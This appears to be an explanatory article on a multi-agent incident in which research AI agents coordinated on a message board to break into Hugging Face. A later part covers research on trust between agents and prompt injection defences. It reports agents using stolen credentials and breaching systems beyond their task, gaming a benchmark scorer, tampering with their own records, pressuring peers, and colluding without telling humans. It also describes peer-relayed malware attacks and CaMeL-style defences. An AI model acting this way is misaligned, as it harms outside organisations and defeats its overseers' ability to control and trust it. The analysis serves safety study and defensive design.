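OpenAI also had a warning on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the old messages, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand how important the communication between agents was. The tests resumed on 7 July.

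About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The research model was trained while agents were using the earlier board.

### Requests that became assignments

Agents often posted questions and requests on the first evening, but most later messages shared information and ideas. By 13 July, agents had posted about 37,000 messages sharing information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 3,800 messages coordinating work, according to a rough automatic count.

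About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent became a leading coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often divided the work and gave parts to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

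The coordinator had no authority over the other agents. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the mistake. An agent in an authorised team usually should do what a coordinator asks, and nothing on the board showed that this coordinator had appointed itself. The handover of unfinished work may also have contributed, as it did in experiments by Wu and colleagues.

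The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, post HOLD to make others wait, or announce a plan and invite a VETO. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was allowed to. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then treated their silence as consent.

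These rules could make an agent more willing to do harm. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could be manipulated because they didn't consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents.

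The same deference could also stop an agent. One agent that had found email credentials on a compromised machine considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The veto apparently came from the agent that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, so that agent objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

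Some practices spread simply because agents saw others using them. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. Other agents gradually followed. One looked at a new mailbox about seven minutes after it was created and decided to make its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

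### Pressure on agents to give up their own tasks

To learn how OpenAI scored the tasks, agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't report the result. Some experiments risked crashing the agent or destroying the program it had to exploit. The coordinator therefore told some agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

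One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in such an experiment but tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, KAM1196A cited a gut feeling against wasting its remaining budget, but also fairness and the value of the information to others. It decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

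The claim that it had nothing to lose rested on a false belief the agents shared. They had found a way to work out any task's flag, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it improperly. They called an agent that had already seen its flag this way "poisoned". But OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so a poisoned agent could have submitted it and passed.

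Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that sacrificing itself would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would expect the group to gain three passes and lose 0.02. But with no check in place, it would be giving up an almost certain pass, and the others would gain nothing because they could already pass the same way. The pressure worked partly because the agents badly misunderstood the stakes.

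Agents sometimes decided for reasons other than budget. One with a very large remaining budget worried that it was throwing away its chance, but agreed to sacrifice itself after others told it to, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. The agent that had invented one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit.

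Some volunteers lost their runs. One agent, persuaded partly by posts on the board, agreed to try something that might crash it beyond recovery and promised to report the result. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone on the board not to repeat the test, which kept others from making the same mistake.

### Why agents joined the attack

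The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day another agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent discovered a flaw in Hugging Face's systems. After another agent reproduced the result and shared it, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in.

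The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The second figure is a share of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. Roughly 480 of the 700 attackers came from this group, so many of the others had probably reached the board more recently. The investigators found that agents arriving during the attack joined in very quickly.

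An AI model examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
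| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The two motives were often hard to separate, because records of other attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

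Helping others appears in the table less often than the investigators' emphasis on it suggests. But every agent with an impossible task could have used knowledge about the scorer, so an agent could seek it for itself and the group at once. Agents also freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

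Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part. It inferred that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets. It took this as a warning and decided to stay away from malicious activity, although agents that joined had the same kind of evidence.

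No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some didn't think reporting was their job, and others saw no easy way to do it but didn't look for one. One agent that found an exposed private key called for urgent action, but it posted the warning on the message board.

### Days of work around a check that did not exist

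*Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to satisfy or deceive a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

The agents understood the published benchmark correctly, but they made the understandable mistake of assuming that OpenAI was using it unchanged. They had read the ExploitGym paper, and some had read the public code, which requires an agent to find the flag and to do so through the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI did not use the second requirement, and OpenAI has since confirmed that its scorer lacked it.

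The message board spread this assumption among the agents. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organised hundreds of agents to work on the problem. Most of them ran on the same model and relied on the same published material, so their agreement added little evidence for the assumption, like the repeated posts about an add-on in the earlier example.

The belief was also hard to test. An agent that expected the flag to fail had little reason to submit it, and one that did submit it would normally stop running before it could tell anyone the result. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at their flags, to avoid poisoning them. The message urging KAM1196A to keep its promise appears to have told it to submit a deliberately wrong flag. If so, submitting that flag could not have shown that the correct one would pass.

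By 11 July, after many failed attempts, one volunteer sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The others learned something from this about how scoring started, but not that the check was missing. Early the next day, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them had ended their runs. The investigators did not examine what the remaining agents submitted, so some may have passed without the others finding out.

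The agents were better at correcting mistakes when they could see the results. Their containers, the isolated environments they worked in, sometimes reset without warning. Some agents initially blamed a shortage of memory, but that theory lost support after others reported resets when memory use was low. Another agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and its peers quickly rejected the prediction. The agents could not correct their belief about the scorer in the same way because they never saw a score.

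### Impersonation and signed messages

For most of the incident, agents identified themselves only by putting a name in the message, so anyone could use any name. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names and posted as another agent, which had triggered something it did not intend. Another agent worried that someone might be impersonating others deliberately: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

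Agents responded by signing messages. An agent posted a public key next to its name and kept a matching secret key, which it used to calculate a signature for each message. Other agents could check the signature against the public key. Signatures could link later messages to the holder of the same key, but could not prove that the holder had any right to give orders.

An agent coordinating much of that day's work introduced the signing scheme. Wijk and colleagues think the scheme was mainly meant to protect decisions about when to stop or go ahead. Another agent planned to sign only high-stakes approvals. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, well under 1% of all the messages on the board. Signing came too late to affect most of the attack on Hugging Face, which had peaked two days earlier.

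Several agents verified signatures before responding. But one saw that a message appeared to be signed and ran a script, apparently without checking whether the signature was forged. It then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

### Did the board cause the attack?

The message board clearly gave agents the means to attack. One agent found the credentials, others found ways into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds more could read about these discoveries on the board. Participation jumped after an agent posted a working result, which also suggests that the board led more agents to take part. It is much less clear whether reading the board made agents willing to do things they would otherwise have refused.

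Impossible tasks gave many of the agents the same motive to look for workarounds before they read any messages. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them were likely to look for similar workarounds even if they couldn't communicate. On 13 May, for instance, an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. OpenAI does not mention any message from another agent that prompted this.

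Training is another possible cause. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes their habit of communicating without permission grew out of that training. Such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating. These agents may therefore already have been inclined to look for peers, help them and break rules.

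The investigators can't separate these causes using the transcripts, because they had no comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the board, so the sample leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never used it. If some of those agents also attacked outside systems on their own, the board would look less important. Even a low rate of attacks among them would not prove that the board caused the others, because agents that search for an unauthorised way to communicate may already be more willing to break other rules.

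One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave both reasons together, which suggests that its peers' example mattered but doesn't show whether the impossible task would have been enough by itself.

An experiment could give agents the same tasks, including some they could solve, with and without access to a shared board. The investigators could not run this experiment with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted research access. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

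### When the investigators' agents took the attackers' side

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify behaviour and summarise events. OpenAI provided free computing credits for this work, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

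These analysts were also agents reading text written by other agents, and they often adopted the point of view of those agents. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second one to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board. The second analyst gave weight to the same supposed authority that had influenced the attackers.

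Wijk and colleagues warn that this bias may have made the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they really were. They also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately deceived them, since GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators checked some findings by hand, but there was so much material that they had to trust the analysts more than they wanted to. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests that the investigators could recognise.

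The basic facts about the board are better supported than the conclusions about motives. An AI analyst traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, which suggests that the transcripts covered most of the activity. The investigators also read many messages themselves. But they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts to support their conclusion that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and they never fully checked the reasons in the table.

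OpenAI also set the period the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the material came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. It excluded the earlier boards in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Because of these limits, some critics dispute that the investigation was independent. The investigators say that, apart from removals they identify, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging future cooperation affected some of their wording and redactions.

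### Ajeya Cotra's reading and her critics'

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find a few agents trying to steal answers. In a personal essay after the report came out, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was most concerned by the number of agents cooperating, the ambition of their projects and their willingness to help each other. She argued that another increase of this size might lead agents to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control as the company handed over more work.

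Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months and objected that AI systems would not have the physical means by then. She later explained that the six months referred only to the first step, when agents would probably become able to form such a hidden group. Another critic gave a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and deception useful. Others put much of the blame on ExploitGym for telling agents to hack software and then giving many of them tasks they couldn't complete.

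The simpler explanation fits the agents' reasons for joining, since 97 of the 100 wanted information about the scorer. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their own runs for others, though those agents often believed they had already failed. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Cotra's scenario doesn't require agents to want power for its own sake, and the attack on Hugging Face happened even though most of the agents seem to have wanted only to pass a test.

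Cotra's estimate of "more than halfway" is hard to assess because there is no agreed measure of the distance to a takeover. The evidence supports her concern about cooperation better than her concern about deception. The investigators found that agents often tried to get past automated checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from people. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be secretive. Their cooperation was also limited. They interfered with each other's work, ignored some requests to stop, and had not found a general way past the imagined check by 13 July.

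OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and plans stronger isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company still treats the incident as a mostly ordinary engineering problem. It also criticizes the technical report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning, although OpenAI's shorter summary quotes several passages. More of that reasoning would help settle the disagreement, especially if it came from agents that found the board but had solvable tasks. If those agents joined the attack as readily as the others, impossible tasks would explain less of what happened, and Cotra's concern about cooperation would be harder to dismiss.

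## How an agent can tell who wrote a message and what the writer may ask

Some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face signed their messages, but a signature could not show whether the sender had any right to give orders. An agent that receives a message from another agent has four things to find out:

- Who wrote this?
- Whom does the writer act for?
- What may the writer ask of me?
- Is what it says true?

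People often lump these together as "trust", but an agent can be sure of one answer and know nothing about the others.

### One signed message

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent, which deals with suppliers, and a payments agent, which pays invoices. The purchasing agent sends the payments agent a signed message saying that a supplier called Hartwell has a new bank account. It asks the payments agent to pay an £18,000 invoice into that account today, and says that Dana, the purchasing manager, has approved it.

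The payments agent's software checks the signature against the purchasing agent's public key and finds it valid.

| Question | What the valid signature shows | What else the payments agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this? | Someone with the purchasing agent's key signed exactly this text | Assurance that nobody has stolen the key |
| Whom does the writer act for? | Nothing | A record of Dana's approval for this invoice |
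| What may it ask? | Nothing | A company rule on who may change bank details |
| Is it true? | Nothing | A call to Hartwell on the number already on file |

Suppose a fraudster's email has hijacked the purchasing agent. The software signs whatever the model sends, so the fraudulent request carries a genuine signature. An infected agent also keeps its key and its name, so each copy of a worm would arrive as a correctly signed message from an agent the recipient knows.

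Signatures still help. They would have exposed the edits that Wiz was able to make to other agents' posts on Moltbook, and they let an investigator trace a hostile message to the agent that first sent it. The signed text should include the recipient and a date or one-time number, or an attacker could resend an old payment request.

Many agents have weaker proof than this. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that ordinary access tokens do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains a token can use it. Account names are even weaker proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts other agents had created.

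### When models obeyed a peer

If nobody tells a model how far to trust other agents, it has to work this out from the situation. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware when the command reached them in three ways. In the direct test, the attacker typed the command to an agent that could run it. In the document test, the agent found the command as hidden text in a document while answering a user's ordinary question. In the peer test, one agent found the hidden text and passed the command to a second agent, which had the tool to run it.

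| How the command arrived | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Typed by the attacker | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Passed on by another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 each resisted at least one of the other attacks but ran the command when another agent asked them to. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

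The percentages are the share of models labelled "vulnerable", meaning that at least one attempt succeeded. Each model faced six versions of the prompt up to three times each. A model that gave in on only 10% of tries would have an 85% chance of being labelled vulnerable over 18 tries (1 − 0.9¹⁸). This lenient rule doesn't fully explain the gap between the peer and document tests, though, because the most effective prompt succeeded against every model in the peer test and 77.8% of models in the document test.

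A more serious problem is that the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it was doing what its designers had set it up to do when it ran the command. The wording also differed. In the direct and document tests, the command came with shouted demands for urgency or orders to ignore what the model knew, which may have put some models on guard. The second agent received the command without them.

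The researchers say their design isolates trust between agents, but the peer test changed the sender, the agent's job and the wording at once. A fairer comparison would give the second agent the same bare command and say it came from the user. If the agent obeyed just as often, its job would explain the result better than any special trust in peers.

A follow-up on three of the models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, supports this reading. The researchers replaced general command access with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the extra command through the tool. The peer attack failed on all three, because the second agent took only the computer's address from the message. The peer attack worked again when the researchers supplied a tool that could itself start other programs.

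Lupinacci and colleagues also found five models that identified the direct request as malicious and carried it out anyway. They call the underlying flaw "capability implies permission", meaning that a model treats having a tool for a task as permission to do it. That explanation fits the follow-up better than a general trust in peers, because the outcome of the peer attack changed with the tool.

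### When Claude agents sabotaged each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes almost the opposite behaviour. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on a shared machine and were told to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

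All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent locked out the others before reversing the lockout.

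Truces between agents sometimes went against their users' instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest between the languages. In one, the agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict peacefully, but no agent had the authority to release another from its user's instructions. In other episodes, agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which left the decision with someone who might have that authority.

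The two tests put agents in very different situations, so they don't show whether models generally trust or distrust their peers. The second agent in the malware test had the job of obeying and no goal that the request could interfere with. The Claude agents had goals that could not all succeed, and they first noticed each other through damage to their work. The same model could easily trust its peers in one test and distrust them in the other. The agents in both tests also had to guess who had sent the others and why, because they weren't told. The situation mattered in the mind virus experiments too, where telling agents that they had joined a social network made them more suspicious of their partners.

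Two other experiments by Anthropic suggest that making models more trusting or less trusting overall would not solve the problem. In the first, an agent made decisions such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the liar when it contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

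In the second, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17–36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. More suspicion would help against the lying scout, but it would make these groups even less likely to believe a member who alone knows a decisive fact.

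### What Agent2Agent settles and what it leaves open

Software can supply some of the information that the models in these experiments lacked. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, gives agents from different companies a common way to exchange tasks. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Another agent reads the card, obtains credentials outside the protocol, and sends them with each request. The receiving server checks the credentials before it accepts the task.

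A2A relies on existing web standards for this, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give software limited access to an account. A provider may also sign its card so readers can detect changes to it.

The developer still has to decide what each caller may do. In the invoice example, A2A could help the payments agent confirm that the request came from the purchasing agent's account. But A2A has no rule about whether that agent may change a supplier's bank details, and it can't establish whether Hartwell has a new account. The developer must also decide how the model should treat the text of a message. Even an Agent Card can carry a prompt injection if the harness shows its descriptions to the model, as the poisoned tool descriptions did in Yildirim and Kultekin's tests.

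### Combining an agent's permissions with a person's

Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), an interview with Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax, proposes a simple rule for what a caller may ask. An agent that does a task for one person should have its own identity, and each request should also carry that person's identity. The agent may then do only what both of them are allowed to do:

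permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions.

Suppose Dana may approve payments up to £10,000 and her agent may request payments up to £25,000. If the agent requested £18,000 on Dana's behalf, the system would refuse because the amount exceeds her limit. The logs would also show both Dana's name and the agent's. If the agent used Dana's login instead, nobody could tell its actions from hers.

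A fraudulent request for £9,000 would still get through unless another rule protected the bank details. Limits on authority reduce the possible loss, but Thakker acknowledges that tighter control over credentials does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

The limits also need to follow a task from one agent to the next, or the confused deputy problem recurs when the second agent has wider permissions. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to pass the limits along a chain of people and agents and narrow the authority at each handover.

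### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn such ideas into practical guidance. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

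Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that more respondents wanted to extend existing standards than replace them. The August post also favors extending them. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, tied to the user or system that operates it, and credentials that expire quickly. But it says consumer agents are harder to handle, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell an agent from its owner if the owner has given it her password. Most agents on a public forum are probably consumer agents.

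*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. A human should become involved when the stakes are high, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, so that a hijacked model can't grant itself new permissions.

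NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems. In mid-November 2026, the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use the term.) Developers therefore have principles to work from but no tested examples from NIST yet.

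### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the data

Identity checks can't make a message from an agent that has been hijacked safe to read. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL.

Suppose Dana asks an agent built this way to pay Hartwell's latest invoice to the account on file. The system works as follows:

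1. A planning model sees Dana's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the account and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the amount, the program calls a second model. This model reads the invoice but has no tools, and it returns only the value the program asked for.
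4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. A payment policy might require, for example, that account numbers come from the company's records.

An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the second model, which can't pay anyone or add a step to the program. The labels matter because an attacker may not need a new step. If the plan takes the account number from the invoice, a false number is enough to redirect the money. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as a version of Willison's earlier dual LLM pattern, which separates a model with tools from a model that reads untrusted text. CaMeL adds the labels and the policy checks.

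The program depends only on the user's request, so untrusted text can't change it, and the contents of that text can reach a tool only where the policy allows. This holds even if every prompt injection succeeds against the second model, which training a model to resist them can't guarantee.

The guarantee does not cover false information. The invoice could state the wrong amount, and the agent would pay it unless a policy set a limit. An attacker can also influence any choice that the plan bases on untrusted text. If Dana asks the agent to pay urgent invoices today and the rest next week, a fraudster can get paid today by marking his invoice urgent.

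CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this drop as comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, including marking untrusted text and repeating the user's instructions around it. Both are similar to methods that Lee and Tiwari tried.

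The loss would be larger for owners who want their agents to follow instructions in messages. If Dana tells her agent to do whatever Ben's email asks, the planning model can't write a useful plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Agents that work together routinely hand over tasks this way.

### Later work on CaMeL

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the restricted version of Python in which CaMeL's plans are written. Some Python features, such as errors, make it hard to predict how information moves through a program, which prevents strong guarantees against leaks. Suppose a program stops with an error whenever a confidential figure is negative and otherwise sends a routine email. An outsider who expects the email can learn from its absence that the figure was negative, even though the agent never sent the figure to anyone. The paper recommends a simpler language designed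 for security, with strict limits on loops and conditions. Its criticism is more about leaks than about whether a stranger's text can add steps to a plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the question to groups of agents, using an example of a prompt injection that starts in a database and spreads from one agent to another. CaMeL depends on knowing which text is the user's request, and this is unclear when the request comes from an agent. If a payments agent passes a purchasing agent's message to its planning model, a hijacked purchasing agent can dictate the plan. If the payments agent treats the message only as data, it has no request to work from.

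A company could solve this by giving the payments agent a standing instruction, for example to pay invoices that the purchasing agent submits, up to £10,000 and only to accounts on file. A message from the purchasing agent would then supply only an invoice number and an amount. Because the company has decided in advance what the purchasing agent may ask, the payments agent doesn't have to judge that from the wording of each message. The drawback is that a genuine change of bank account has to wait for a human.

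### The case for verified identity and reputation

Researchers and companies disagree about which of two approaches should come first. Some would build an identity system that lets agents recognise each other and remember who has been reliable. Others would have agents treat every message from a peer as data rather than as instructions, however trustworthy the sender. Many people combine the two, and NIST's principles include elements of both.

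Anthropic's experiment with the lying scout shows the value of stable identities. An agent could learn to ignore the liar only because it knew which scout had sent each report. If the scouts could change names every round, the agent would have to average all the reports, including the false ones. Anthropic argues that human societies rely on courts, peer review and reputation to catch misplaced trust, whereas agents so far have "no reputation to lose". Stable identities also let a company cut off one bad agent without closing the whole channel.

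A public forum has no employer to issue identities, but other methods may work. In a comment on NIST's proposal, astral100 (2026, *Re*) recommended adding decentralised identifiers, which let the holder of a name prove control of it without relying on a central registry.

A trusted agent that becomes infected is the hardest case for this approach. Suppose an agent has given 1,000 pieces of good advice, and other agents trust anyone whose record is at least 95% good. After adopting a payload, the agent could send 52 hostile messages before its record fell below the threshold, even if readers reported every one. Giving more weight to recent messages would shorten this period, but the agent would still have a perfect record when it sent the first hostile message, so attackers would have good reason to target the most respected agents.

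An agent's record may also be out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while others' trust in it stays the same. An owner can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the agent's name. Agents are also easy to copy, so one person could run many accounts that vouch for each other.

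SpruceID, a company that sells identity systems, recognised part of this problem when it compared prompt injection to a presentation attack, in which someone shows a biometric scanner a fake, such as a copied fingerprint. The comparison is useful but incomplete. A better scanner can detect the copy, but a hijacked agent presents no fake credential to detect because it has the real key and account.

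### The case for treating every message as data

Treating peers' messages as data avoids this problem, because the protection doesn't depend on who sent them. ClawWorm's setup advice couldn't change the reader's files, whether it came from a stranger or a trusted colleague. This approach also needs no registry, and it works when an honest sender has copied something hostile.

Agents can still learn from each other's claims if they have a way to check them. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed each other's reports, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently. The team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its findings came from parts of the code that the independent agents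 had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

The experiment suggests that agents can exchange some useful information with little trust in each other, because if an agent can reproduce a flaw, it doesn't matter who reported it. But the experiment didn't test CaMeL or anything like it, since it did not restrict how agents used the forum.

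This approach is much harder to apply to a forum for exchanging advice. Suppose an owner sends her agent to Moltbook to learn better ways of working. The most useful posts tell the reader to do something. If the agent may only treat them as data, it can bring back a list of tips but can't follow any. If it may follow them, strangers are choosing its actions again. The owner could approve each tip, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

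Verifying a writer's identity doesn't solve this either, because no forum member has the right to instruct another member's agent, however good its reputation. A good record can only make a tip more likely to be true. Refusing all advice would be safe, but it would defeat the purpose of visiting the forum. The earlier defences also reduced cooperation, but less severely.

The owner can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding beforehand what the agent may change and how it should judge the result. She might let it adjust her backup schedule, test each suggestion on a copy, and keep those that make the backups faster without losing files. A post would then supply only a value to try. This works for advice with a measurable result, as long as the test also catches harmful side effects.

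It doesn't work for advice about whom to believe or which rules to follow, because an agent that adopts such advice will then use it to judge whether adopting it was a good idea. The messages behind ClawWorm and the mind viruses often contained requests for this kind of change to the files that shape how an agent reads everything else. The owner should have to approve such changes through a channel that forum posts can't reach, even when the advice comes from an agent with a verified name and an excellent record.
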